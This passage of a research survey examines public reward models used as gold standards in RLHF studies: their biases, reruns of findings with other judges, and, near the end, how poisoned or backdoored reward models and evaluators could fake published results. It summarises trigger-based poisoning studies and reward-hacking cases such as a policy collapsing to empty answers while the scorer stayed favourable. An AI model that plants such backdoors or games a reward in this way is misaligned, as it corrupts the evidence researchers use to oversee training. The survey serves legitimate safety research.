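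Zhang and colleagues count a model as unbiased if it prefers each version 50 per cent of the time, because the two versions have the same content. That standard is debatable, since readers may find lists easier to use, as the raters of Bharadwaj and colleagues apparently did. If so, ArmoRM is wrong not to favour lists. The two studies used different pairs, so we can't tell from their figures which checkpoint is closer to people on lists. It is harder to believe that readers would prefer bold text 98 per cent of the time.

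With ArmoRM as gold, an online training method could gain a lead over an offline one simply by using more bold text. Zhang and colleagues trained policies against reward models that they had deliberately biased toward bold text and lists. PPO and an online version of DPO, which keep generating and scoring new answers, exploited that bias much more than ordinary DPO did on a fixed set of pairs. Zhang and colleagues also report strong format preferences in Skywork-Critic, but that model is an LLM judge, and the figures are not direct evidence about Skywork-Reward.

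There is some evidence that ArmoRM does not favour longer responses. Its formula corrects for verbosity, and *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for examining reward models, found almost no effect of length on ArmoRM's scores. The same probes found that a Skywork checkpoint penalized length, contrary to the result of Bharadwaj and colleagues, and that both models penalized flattery. But the library's default probes use three pairs for length and two for flattery, and the paper treats the results as indicating direction only, so they are not a good reason to doubt Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, which used 100 pairs. It is reasonable to expect less length bias in ArmoRM than in the Skywork v0.2 models, because ArmoRM's probe result agrees with its design.

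A gold model that shows no bias toward a feature on matched pairs can still favor that feature in an experiment. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4.1-mini answered 1,000 prompts with and without the keyword "AI". A Skywork-Reward model and three other public checkpoints more often preferred the answers without it. Yet when the same four models scored a policy's samples for best-of-n, the samples with the keyword received higher average scores, probably because the keyword appeared alongside other features that the models reward. Matched pairs control for those features, but optimization selects whole answers, so it can favor the keyword along with them.

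### Newer checkpoints

The comparison with human votes covers only the older Skywork generation. For Skywork-Reward-V2, the best available evidence is RM-Bench, a benchmark that contains right and wrong answers in both plain and elaborate styles. In its Easy part the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in its Hard part the wrong answer does. A reward model that judged only content would score the same on both. The percentages below come from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models.

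| Checkpoint | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 70.5 | 49.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 42.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 56.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 86.5 |

On the Hard part, neither v0.2 model did better than guessing, and the Gemma one scored below chance. The largest V2 model built on Llama did much better but still lost more than 10 points when style and content conflicted, while the smallest V2 model lost 35. A Gemma 2 9B model that the researchers trained on the v0.2 data scored 42.4 per cent on the Hard part, almost the same as the Skywork model three times its size. This suggests that a larger model would not have fixed the weakness without better data.

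*RewardExplainer* (2026) supports the view that V2 has improved but still has such biases. A V2 checkpoint did better than two older reward models on benchmarks for superficial preferences, and further training against those preferences still improved its scores.

### Outside ordinary chat

Researchers also use checkpoints for tasks that the preference data may barely cover. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested one such task, using stored information about a user. Participants built profiles from their ChatGPT histories and recent experiences. For each of their past questions, a language model wrote one answer with access to nine relevant memories and one without. The participants said which answer they would rather receive. After quality checks, 821 judgements from 87 people remained, and the researchers tested reward models on the 291 pairs with a clear preference.

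Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with the memories in its input, was right 52.9 per cent of the time, while always choosing the answer without memories would have been right 55.0 per cent of the time. With 291 pairs the standard error is about 3 points, so the checkpoint was not reliably worse than this rule, but it clearly could not replace the participants. The checkpoint scored 77.3 per cent on PPE Preference, and the participants' inconsistency explains only part of the drop. When ten of them repeated some judgements three days later, they chose the same side in 74 per cent of the pairs where they had first expressed a strong preference.

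The checkpoint's errors mostly favoured answers that used memories. It chose these answers in 81.1 per cent of pairs, while the participants chose them in 45.0 per cent. When the researchers removed the memories from its input, the tendency reversed, but accuracy rose only to 58.8 per cent. The checkpoint may favour answers that use memories because it treats any match between the answer and the supplied context as a sign of relevance.

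This bias would badly distort a comparison of personalization methods. Participants liked memories least when the instructions pushed the language model to use them as much as possible, preferring the answer with memories 35 per cent of the time and the answer without them 49 per cent, with the rest tied. Under cautious instructions, the figures were 43 and 41 per cent. A gold model that nearly always rewards the use of memories would probably favour the more aggressive instructions, reversing the order these figures suggest. This reversal is an inference, because the study did not compare the two kinds of instruction head to head.

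### Why a high benchmark rank does not rule these biases out

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B for bias while that checkpoint led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. A leaderboard position reflects accuracy on a particular set of answer pairs, so a bias lowers a model's position only if the worse answer has the favoured feature in some of those pairs.

The original RewardBench has very few pairs in which only the worse answer is formatted. Zhang and colleagues found that only the worse answer has bold text in 0.13 per cent of Chat Hard pairs and 0.04 per cent of Safety pairs. A reward model that always scored bold text higher would lose almost no accuracy on these pairs. It could even gain accuracy in the ordinary Chat category, where only the better answer has bold text in 1.44 per cent of pairs and there are no pairs in which only the worse answer does.

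Bharadwaj and colleagues found the same insensitivity when they trained the checkpoints further on pairs in which the rejected answer was padded, vague or full of jargon. After this training, the checkpoints chose the longer answer in 45 per cent of pairs, down from 60, and the one with more jargon in about 23 per cent, down from 48. The average RewardBench score changed by less than a point. Two versions of a checkpoint could therefore have nearly the same RewardBench score but lead to opposite conclusions in a comparison of length-control methods.

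A reward model's rank on RewardBench is still related to some of its other behavior. Christian and colleagues found in 2025 that models close together on RewardBench also tended to rank single tokens similarly, although the base model explained further differences. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that, among 24 models with published RewardBench scores, higher-scoring models were more accurate on safety, moral norms and ethics (rank correlation 0.80). They also avoided stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52) more often. The correlation was −0.37 for gender stereotypes, which could be chance, and −0.09 for the size of the gender bias on WinoGender. The results for race and religion came largely from differences between base-model families. Within a family, higher-scoring models did not show fewer stereotypes of either kind.

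## What happens to a finding when the gold model is changed

Even when a checkpoint is known to be biased, researchers have to repeat an experiment with a different gold model to learn whether the published finding is wrong, and few groups have done so. It takes less compute to keep the finished policies and score their answers with another model. This can reveal a faulty scorer, but the policies still reflect the original gold model's labels. Changing the labeller as well means retraining every proxy and policy.

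### A new scorer for finished policies

Raychev and colleagues studied generative reward models, which are language models that judge two responses by writing which is better. An answer-only judge writes its verdict immediately, while a thinking judge writes out its reasoning first. The researchers wanted to know which kind trains better policies, and they chose creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

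They trained their gold model, a 32B Qwen3 model, on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, taking the story with more votes as the better one. The gold model relabelled about 21,800 other pairs, and they trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on these labels. They then used each judge to train a policy with online DPO. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy learned from the pair unless the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts. The gold model's comparisons gave each snapshot an Elo rating, on which a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64 per cent.

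Thinking judges were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size on pairs with gold labels, but they usually trained worse policies. Policies trained with answer-only judges reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Their lead averaged 126 points across all eight, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the lead was above zero in five settings, but the intervals cover only uncertainty in the comparisons. The variation between training runs is unknown because each setting had only one run per kind of judge.

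The gold model was also an answer-only judge, and all the models in the study came from the Qwen3 family. Raychev and colleagues suggest that, on the unusual stories that policies write late in training, the gold model and the answer-only judges may both revert to preferences they had before fine-tuning. If so, part of the lead would reflect similarity to the gold model. They haven't tested this, but it is somewhat suspicious that, with a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94 per cent of the stories at the gold peak had the same opening line.

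As a check, a different model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, compared stories from two of the settings, in which 4B and 14B judges had trained 4B policies. The stories came from each policy's snapshot with the highest gold rating, using 40 prompts per setting. The new judge preferred the answer-only side in 17 of 40 comparisons in the 4B-judge setting and 25 of 40 in the 14B-judge setting. The total was 42 of 80, or 52.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 41.7 to 63.1.

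This doesn't settle which kind of judge trains better policies. Even if the true win rate were 55 per cent, it would take about 400 comparisons to put that rate two standard errors above an even split. But the gold ratings imply that the answer-only side should have won about three quarters of the 80 comparisons, which is well outside the interval. Either the gold model exaggerated the lead, or the new judge made many random errors, which would pull its figure towards 50 per cent. The new judge also used a different rubric, which included an instruction not to favour length. And it was another Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning, so it may share some of the gold model's preferences. Raychev and colleagues call their main ranking "conditional on its learned reference rather than a universal human-quality result".

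Several groups that used an LLM judge have rescored their policies with other judges, and mostly found that gains shrank but did not disappear. *How2Everything* (2026) trained three models with reinforcement learning to write step-by-step instructions. Their scores rose by 10 to 13 points under the study's own judge, 9 to 11 under GPT-5 and 7 to 9 under Gemini 2.5 Pro. The order of the models by gain was less stable, with Olmo-3-7B gaining the most under GPT-5 and the least under Gemini. In *Autorubric* (2026), a gain of 0.039 under the judge used in training fell to 0.023 under an independent judge. The smaller gain could be chance, since there were 81 prompts. The models also wrote new responses for the second test, so the change of judge may not explain the whole difference.

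Comparisons of methods and snapshots have also held when the judge was changed. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), policies trained with the new reward model beat those trained with its rivals under the original judge, and again under DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-k2.5. *Firefly* (2026) tested 15 snapshots of a model learning to call software tools. One Qwen3 model originally served as both the judge and the tool simulator. The same snapshot scored highest when a larger Qwen3 model, and then Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaced it in both roles.

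### Two gold models from one developer

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used two gold models from the start. They borrow the economists' term "rent" for a rise in proxy score that the gold score doesn't confirm. Their main measure is the share of the proxy gain that is rent,

$$1-\frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p},$$

where $\Delta z_p$ and $\Delta z_g$ are the gains in proxy and gold score on a common scale. If the proxy score rises by 1.0 and the gold score by 0.4, the share is 0.6.

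Wang and colleagues computed the gold score by averaging the scores of two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one built on Qwen3-8B and the other on Llama-3.1-8B. They used it to label about 111,500 pairs of answers by small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 policies, and trained proxies from the same three families on those labels. They then ran reinforcement learning with every combination of Qwen and Llama policies and proxies. After 600 steps, between 41 and 66 per cent of the proxy gain was rent, and the gold score had levelled off but hardly fallen.

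The policies also behaved differently depending on which proxy they were trained against. Wang and colleagues asked them about laws, novels and towns that don't exist. The starting policies already invented details in 83 and 95 per cent of their answers. After training against the Qwen-based proxy, the figures were 97 and 100 per cent, and after training against the Llama-based proxy they were 17 and 30 per cent. The figures fell with the Llama-based proxy because the policies had learned to avoid answering, and they left most ordinary factual questions unanswered too. The answers were classified by a Gemma 4 model that had been told the things didn't exist. This finding therefore doesn't depend on the gold models' scores, although the gold models had labelled the proxies' training data.

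To check the gold score, Wang and colleagues compared the two gold models with each other and with outside judges. The gold models' scores correlated at 0.925, and they chose the same answer on 91.4 per cent of 444 pairs. Two Gemma 4 judges agreed with the averaged gold score on 85.4 and 86.4 per cent of pairs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed on 87.0 per cent of the pairs it decided. Haiku left many pairs undecided because it picked the same position when the answers were swapped. Counting each of those pairs as half an agreement lowers its rate to about 79 per cent.

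The 91.4 per cent is weak evidence that either gold model is right, because the two share a developer and a data pipeline. A mistaken preference that survived Skywork AI's filtering would probably reach both checkpoints. Suppose the two scores are

$$g_1=h+c+e_1,\qquad g_2=h+c+e_2,$$

where $h$ is the value that people place on a response, $c$ is an error that both models make, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are errors of equal variance that each makes separately. If all these parts are independent, the correlation between the models is

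$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h)+\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)+\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

Only the sum of $\mathrm{Var}(h)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(c)$ appears, so the correlation can't reveal how much of what the models share is error. If everything is normally distributed, a correlation of 0.925 fits each of these cases:

| Variance of the shared error $c$ | Correlation between the gold models | Each model's agreement with people |
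|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 91% |
| A quarter of the variance of $h$ | 0.925 | 83% |
| Equal to the variance of $h$ | 0.925 | 74% |

Averaging the two models, as Wang and colleagues did, halves the variance of the separate errors but leaves $c$ as it was.

A correlation over many prompts can also be high because both models score answers to simple prompts highly and answers to hard prompts poorly, even if they disagree about which answer to a given prompt is better. If half of the variance in the scores came from the prompts and the models agreed perfectly on that half, a total correlation of 0.925 would mean a correlation of only 0.85 within a prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) warns that high overall agreement does not validate choices between answers to the same prompt, which are the choices best-of-n makes. The 91.4 per cent figure comes from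 comparing pairs of answers, so it doesn't have this weakness.

The two gold models suited one of the study's questions, whether a policy gains from a proxy of its own family. Reward models inherit values from their base models, so a single Qwen-based gold model might have biased the answer. The Qwen-based model did score Qwen answers about 0.05 standard deviations higher than the Llama-based one did. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with each gold model alone and with the Gemma judges, and got results in the same direction each time. Proxies overrated their own family's answers by about 0.1 standard deviations, but optimization did not increase this advantage. The same pair of gold models would be a poor check on a claim about padding or vagueness, because the likely source of error there is the preference data.

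The Gemma and Claude judges are better evidence, because Skywork AI had no part in making them. They also agreed with the gold score nearly as often as they agreed with one another, which was between 86 and 89 per cent of the time. No person judged any of the pairs, so reward models and LLM judges may still share preferences that people don't have.

### When gold scores enter training

In their last experiment, Wang and colleagues used the gold score in training. They "audited" a share of the policy's answers, replacing each audited answer's proxy score with its gold score, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer by more than a set amount. This meant the gold score was no longer a neutral measure, because the policy could gain reward by exploiting the gold models' mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the main outcome to the share of 300 prompts on which the two Gemma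 4 judges preferred the final policy's answer to the starting policy's.

They also reported the gold scores, so the two measures can be compared. The policy and the main proxy are Qwen models in every condition. In the two conditions with two proxies, the second proxy comes from another model family.

| Training condition | Gold score | Win rate under the Gemma judges |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 1.67 | 66.6% |
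| 2% of answers audited, heavy fine | 1.72 | 67.2% |
| 5% audited, medium fine | 1.71 | 70.9% |
| 5% audited, no fine | 1.73 | 68.0% |
| 20% audited, light fine | 1.90 | 71.4% |
| Audits of answers on which two proxies disagree | 1.67 | 73.1% |
| Gold score used for every answer | 2.24 | 75.7% |
| Penalty for length | 1.27 | 60.4% |
| Lower score of two proxies | 1.78 | 61.4% |

The two measures rank the same conditions best and worst but order the other seven quite differently, and the rank correlation across all nine is only about 0.5. This is surprising because the judges and the gold score agreed on about 86 per cent of individual pairs. Some of the difference in ranking is noise, since several conditions' gold scores differ by less than repeated runs of a single condition do.

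The last row matters most for research on overoptimization. It takes the lower of two proxies' scores, a version of the cautious ensemble that Coste and colleagues tested, but with proxies from different model families. The gold score wasn't used in training the ensemble, so it was as neutral here as in an ordinary study. The ensemble beat training on a single proxy on the gold score, but the judges put it 5 points behind. Its answers were also much longer, at 728 tokens compared with 424. If Wang and colleagues had relied on the gold score, they would have reported that the ensemble helps. They ran it only twice, and the judges' win rates differed considerably between the two runs, so this reversal needs repeating before anyone rejects cautious ensembles because of it.

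The experiment's conclusion that frequent audits with light fines work better than rare audits with heavy ones is based on the judges' evaluations. Each tenfold increase in audit frequency, at the same expected fine, raised the win rate by 3.9 points, and the increase was nearly the same for each of the two Gemma judges.

### A new labeller as well

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, whether active preference learning (APL) beat ordinary sampling depended on which model supplied the labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of APL more widely, comparing it with choosing pairs at random. This version picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain what to write, then the pairs of answers whose implied rewards differ most.

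The judges were a small DeBERTa reward model (weak), Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (strong), Beaver-7B (for safety) and three sizes of GPT-5. In each experiment, the same judge labelled the training pairs and determined how often the final policy beat its starting point. The table counts the combinations of policy, judge and task in which random selection had the higher average win rate over three runs.

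| Judge | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 7 of 9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Beaver | 0 of 3 | not tested | not tested | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5 models | 3 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 |

The paper's main conclusion, that APL has no consistent advantage over random selection, holds across the judges, but which method scores higher depends on the judge. On instruction following, random selection scored higher under DeBERTa for all three policies, while APL scored higher under Skywork for the same three. APL was ahead in every comparison under Beaver and behind in every comparison under GPT-5, so a group using only Beaver would have reached the opposite ranking from one using only GPT-5. Many of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, and some come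 from single runs in which training broke down. The practical advice to select at random is safer than the ranking. APL took about 20 times as long per training cycle (181 seconds against 9), so random selection is the better choice even if the two methods tie.

One of those breakdowns shows how badly a model can fail when it is both labeller and scorer. Oh and colleagues sampled 16 answers at intervals while training a Gemma-2B policy with Beaver. By step 300, 15 of the 16 were empty, and by step 500 all of them were. Beaver still gave the policy a win rate above 70 per cent. Anyone reading the answers would have seen the problem immediately, and a scorer that penalized empty answers would have exposed it. Oh and colleagues also tracked the policy's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, and in some runs it fell sharply while the win rate stayed high.

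Oh and colleagues changed both roles at once, so their results can't show whether a reversal came from the labels or from the scores. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) gives some evidence about labels alone. It compared Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B with an LLM judge as labellers. The Skywork model scored higher on RewardBench 2, but in early experiments its labels produced significantly worse policies, so the researchers used the LLM judge.

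Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, replaced the gold model in both roles to check BSPO, a remedy for overoptimization that keeps the policy close to the kind of text the proxy was trained on. The proxy has a second output that estimates how probable each token would be in its training data. During policy training, any token with an estimated probability below 1 in 10,000 gets a very low value. The proxies agreed with the gold model on which answer was better in 72 to 76 per cent of pairs when the policy's answer had no such tokens, and in 58 to 62 per cent when it had some.

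The original gold model was a Llama 3 8B model that Dai and colleagues had trained on 57,000 UltraFeedback pairs. By its scores, BSPO kept improving while most of five other methods, including PPO and two kinds of ensemble, declined. For the rerun they removed the gold model. They trained a new 7B reward model on UltraFeedback's own labels, optimized policies against it with three of the methods, and had GPT-4o compare the answers. These are the win rates against the starting policy:

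| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The methods ranked in the same order, and PPO again improved slightly before getting worse. BSPO's lead is convincing, but the other two methods' declines are small, and the paper gives no error margins for them. The appendix calls these results "human evaluation", although GPT-4o made all the judgements. The replacement is also less independent than it looks, because both reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences from UltraFeedback and a later OpenAI model judged the outcome. If those models all overrate the same sort of answer, the rerun would repeat the error.

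### The comparison with people

The 2023 AlpacaFarm study is still the best test of a substitute for human judgment, because Dubois and colleagues also trained the same methods on human labels and had people judge the results. The correlation between the simulated and human rankings was 0.98, but that figure includes models such as GPT-4 and an untuned LLaMA, which differ so much that almost any judge would order them correctly. The correlation was 0.94 for only the models that Dubois and colleagues trained.

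Four methods that learn from preferences ranked in the same order in both versions. The figures are win rates against Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

| Method | Simulated raters | People |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (training on the best-of-n answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Binary FeedME (training on the preferred answers) | 36.6% | 37.9% |

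This is good evidence for the order, but not for the size of the gaps. People put PPO 4.4 points ahead of best-of-n, while the simulated raters put it only 1.8 points ahead, a lead of about one standard error. The simulated raters also reversed two neighbouring pairs. People preferred a model trained on 10,000 demonstrations to one trained on 52,000, and they preferred PPO to ChatGPT, which was told to keep its answers short.

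The simulation ranked methods well, but its labels were poor for training. In human evaluation, a PPO policy trained on the simulated pool's labels won 43 per cent of comparisons, slightly less than the 44 per cent of its starting point. A PPO policy trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50 per cent, and one trained on human labels won 55 per cent. The single prompt's labels were more useful for training because they were more consistent, with a variance of 0.1 compared with 0.35 for human raters, even though this was the substitute that hid overoptimization. A substitute can therefore rank methods correctly but mislead about the quality of the resulting policy, or the reverse.

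Dubois and colleagues used single-turn instructions, a 7B starting model and a small group of crowdworkers who tended to like long answers. They replaced the crowdworkers with LLM judges designed to resemble them, so the high correlation doesn't carry over to a reward model picked from a leaderboard.

### The tests so far

The table adds two reruns described earlier, by Liu and colleagues and by Razin and colleagues.

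| Finding | Original gold model | Replacement | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only judges train better policies than thinking judges (Raychev and colleagues) | 32B Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes | Qwen3-235B, as scorer only | Unclear, 42 wins of 80 |
| Proxies overrate their own family, but optimization doesn't enlarge the advantage (Wang and colleagues) | Average of two Skywork-Reward-V2 models | Each model alone, then Gemma 4 judges | Yes |
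| The lower score of two proxies trains a better policy than one proxy (Wang and colleagues) | Average of two Skywork-Reward-V2 models | Gemma 4 judges, as scorers only | No, but only two runs |
| APL has no consistent advantage over random selection (Oh and colleagues) | None, several judges compared | DeBERTa, Skywork, Beaver and GPT-5 in turn | Yes, but the order of the methods changed |
| BSPO prevents overoptimization better than PPO or an ensemble (Dai and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback labels, GPT-4o as scorer | Yes |
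| PPO beats best-of-n and expert iteration (Dubois and colleagues) | Pool of 13 simulated raters | People | Yes |
| Policies don't overoptimize (Dubois and colleagues) | Single GPT-4 prompt | People | No |
| SEA needs fewer labels than its rivals (Liu and colleagues) | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini | Yes, but the order of the rivals changed |
| Reward variance and accuracy together predict gains (Razin and colleagues) | ArmoRM | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | Yes, less closely |

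Seven studies are a small basis for judging a practice this common. A method with a large lead usually kept it, while the order of close competitors often changed. This pattern may be too favourable, because in every case the researchers were retesting their own finding, and researchers have less reason to publish a rerun that contradicts them. Wen and colleagues covered many more cases, with 90 combinations of gold model and proxy, but they compared proxies with one another and didn't retest a published result.

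Only Dubois and colleagues replaced the substitute for human judgment with human raters. No study in the table did this for a finding based on ArmoRM or a Skywork checkpoint.

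## What a deliberately poisoned gold model could do to published findings

The biases described above are accidents of data and training. Someone could also plant a bias on purpose, usually by altering part of a reward model's preference data. The attacker can choose a bias that a careful author wouldn't think to check for, unlike a preference for long answers. The attacker can also tie the bias to a trigger, such as a rare word, a topic or a turn of phrase, so that the reward model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. If one method's answers contain the trigger more often than another's, the errors will consistently favour one of the methods.

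### Three routes into a result

If a poisoned gold model labels the training pairs, every proxy trained on those labels can learn the false preference. Policies optimized against the proxies then produce more of the favoured feature, and the gold model scores that as higher quality. An ensemble of proxies would not help, as with an accidental bias.

A poisoned gold model used for scoring can distort a study even when the training was sound. Even if the researchers collected their training labels from people, the model still raises the average score of whichever method's answers contain the trigger more often.

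A poisoned reference model matters mainly in research on poisoning. To test a defence, researchers usually poison a policy, apply the defence and measure the remaining damage with a reward model they trust. Suppose the attack lowers an undefended policy's score by 30 points and a defended policy's by 28. If the reference model adds 25 points for a feature found in 80 per cent of the defended policy's answers, the measured drop for that policy is 8 points instead of 28. Researchers would then report that the defence removed 73 per cent of the damage, when it removed 7 per cent.

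### The size of a false lead

Suppose methods A and B are equally good, but a certain feature appears in 40 per cent of A's outputs and 5 per cent of B's. If the gold model adds 0.5 standard deviations for that feature, A gains a false lead of

$$0.40\times 0.5-0.05\times 0.5=0.175$$

standard deviations. With independent, normally distributed scores, A would win about 55 per cent of comparisons. On 1,000 prompts the lead would be nearly four standard errors from zero, so a significance test would support it.

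Many published improvements are about this size. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), which used a Llama 3.2 3B policy for this test, three variants of DPO beat ordinary DPO in 51, 56 and 60 per cent of comparisons. Wang and colleagues tested a two-proxy ensemble whose gold score was 0.11 higher than a single proxy's. Large effects are safer. For example, a win rate of 70 per cent corresponds to a lead of 0.74 standard deviations, more than this feature could produce even if it appeared in all of A's outputs and none of B's.

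An accidental bias, such as ArmoRM's preference for bold text, could give a similar lead, but a reviewer can think to count bold text. A planted feature is harder to detect because only the attacker knows what it is.

The feature would also affect the training labels. If it appears in 5 per cent of the starting policy's answers, 9.5 per cent of random pairs contain it in exactly one answer. The bonus would change the winner in about 14 per cent of those pairs, which is about 1.3 per cent of all labels. Researchers have altered similar shares of preference data in poisoning experiments, but the preference in their altered pairs was stronger. Here the answer with the feature would win only 64 per cent of the pairs in which just one answer has it.

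### Poisoned preference data

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator labelling Anthropic's public data on harmless and harmful answers. In a small share of the pairs, the annotator added a secret word to the prompt and labelled the harmful answer as the better one. The table shows how often their 7B reward models chose the harmless answer.

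| Share of pairs altered | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Altering 0.5 per cent of the data, or 212 pairs, was enough to make the reward model prefer the harmful answer more often than not when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall. A 13B reward model was about as vulnerable.

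The policy was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. After one epoch of PPO, the secret word made policies give harmful answers only if Rando and Tramèr had altered about 5 per cent of the pairs. Three per cent was enough when they trained for two epochs or limited the attack to one harmful topic. At lower rates, the reward model was corrupt but the policy still behaved safely. This suggests that a poisoned gold model would do more damage as a scorer than as a labeller, because its scores enter the result directly.

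Their trigger was a word in the prompt, and competing methods in a gold-model study normally answer the same prompts. Such a trigger would help whichever method gave the worse answers, but only on prompts containing the word. A trigger based on a feature of the answers is a more relevant test.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) planted a preference of that sort. They wanted a policy to mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, either favourably or unfavourably. They added pairs amounting to 1 per cent of a Reddit dataset and 4.6 per cent of an Anthropic dataset on helpfulness. The reward models' accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72 per cent. But in 80 to 95 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset and the sentiment, they preferred an answer with the planted mention to the answer that people had originally preferred. Clean reward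 models did so in 22 per cent of pairs on the Anthropic data and 65 per cent on the Reddit data, so the Reddit model had part of this preference even without the added pairs.

They then trained policies for three rounds on the best of 32 answers to each prompt, chosen by the poisoned reward model. The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment. On the Anthropic data, all six favourable attacks led the policy to mention the target in answers to at least 95 per cent of test prompts, including prompts unrelated to it. The reward rose throughout training, so a study that used it to measure quality would have reported steady improvement.

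When a clean reward model chose among the same policies' answers, it selected few with the planted mention until most answers contained it. A separate scorer may therefore expose the problem early, but not after the policy has stopped producing answers without the mention.

Baumgärtner and colleagues also planted mentions of the target in the data used for the policy's supervised training. They estimate that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the clean policy already mentions the target in more than about 5 per cent of its samples. The maker of a poisoned public checkpoint can poison only the reward model, since they have no control over the policies that other groups start from. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained their policies directly against the poisoned model, so the experiment doesn't test how much of a planted preference survives when a proxy has to learn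 it from gold labels.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that policies resist preferences that a reward model learns easily. Wu and colleagues planted triggers in training data for small Qwen and Gemma models. After supervised training on poisoned data, the models showed the planted behaviour on more than 90 per cent of triggered inputs, compared with at most 30 per cent after DPO. The DPO models had learned to rank answers as the attacker wanted, but only partly followed that ranking when writing their own. Wu and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

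An attacker can also damage one kind of judgement without using a trigger. *SAFER* (2025) flipped between 0.5 and 5 per cent of a reward model's training labels, using internal features related to safety to choose which pairs to flip. The resulting models judged safety less accurately but kept most of their accuracy on ordinary chat. A simpler way of choosing the pairs damaged both. A gold model with this fault would be a poor scorer for safety methods, but its chat results would give little sign of the problem.

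In some experiments, labels passed on a trait to the student model despite having no visible connection between that trait and the text. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that biased LLM judges could pass behavioural traits to neutral student models through preference labels. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found similar transfer in 48 experiments where the student trained only on its own outputs and the judge's scores for them. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), selected subsets of a public preference dataset made several student models more sycophantic or more misaligned. If a gold reward model can do the same, reading the labelled pairs would not reveal what the proxies had learned from them. However, the judges in the first two studies were general language models, and it is unclear how much a reward model that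 outputs only a learned score would transmit.

### Backdoored evaluators

The nearest evidence on poisoned scoring comes from *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper fine-tuned a 7B Mistral model, the evaluator, to grade answers from 1 to 5, and poisoned 10 per cent of its training data. A second model, the candidate, had learned to put a rare word in every answer. The evaluator graded the candidate's answers to 80 prompts, as did GPT-4o-mini as an outside check.

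| What the attacker controls in the evaluator's data | Score before poisoning | Score after poisoning | GPT-4o-mini's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text only | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.60 |
| The text and the labels | 1.35 | 2.96 | 1.64 |
| The text, the labels and the choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 1.61 |

An attacker with full control, which corresponds to publishing a poisoned checkpoint, raised a very poor candidate's score to nearly perfect. Poisoning only 1 per cent of the data raised the score from about 1.4 to 4.6. When the evaluator instead picked the better of two answers, the candidate's win rate against a Gemma model rose from 22.5 to 95 per cent. The attack could also lower a competitor's scores. When a competitor's answers contained the trigger, a fully poisoned evaluator gave at least 96 per cent of them the lowest score.

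Weaker attackers were less successful. When an attacker controlled only the text, a trigger based on style or sentence structure slightly lowered the candidate's score instead of raising it.

In the earlier example, the feature was 35 percentage points more common in A's answers than in B's. A bonus as large as the one under full control would give A a false lead of about 1.2 points on the five-point scale, and a bonus as large as the one in the weakest successful attack would give it a false lead of about 0.35 points.

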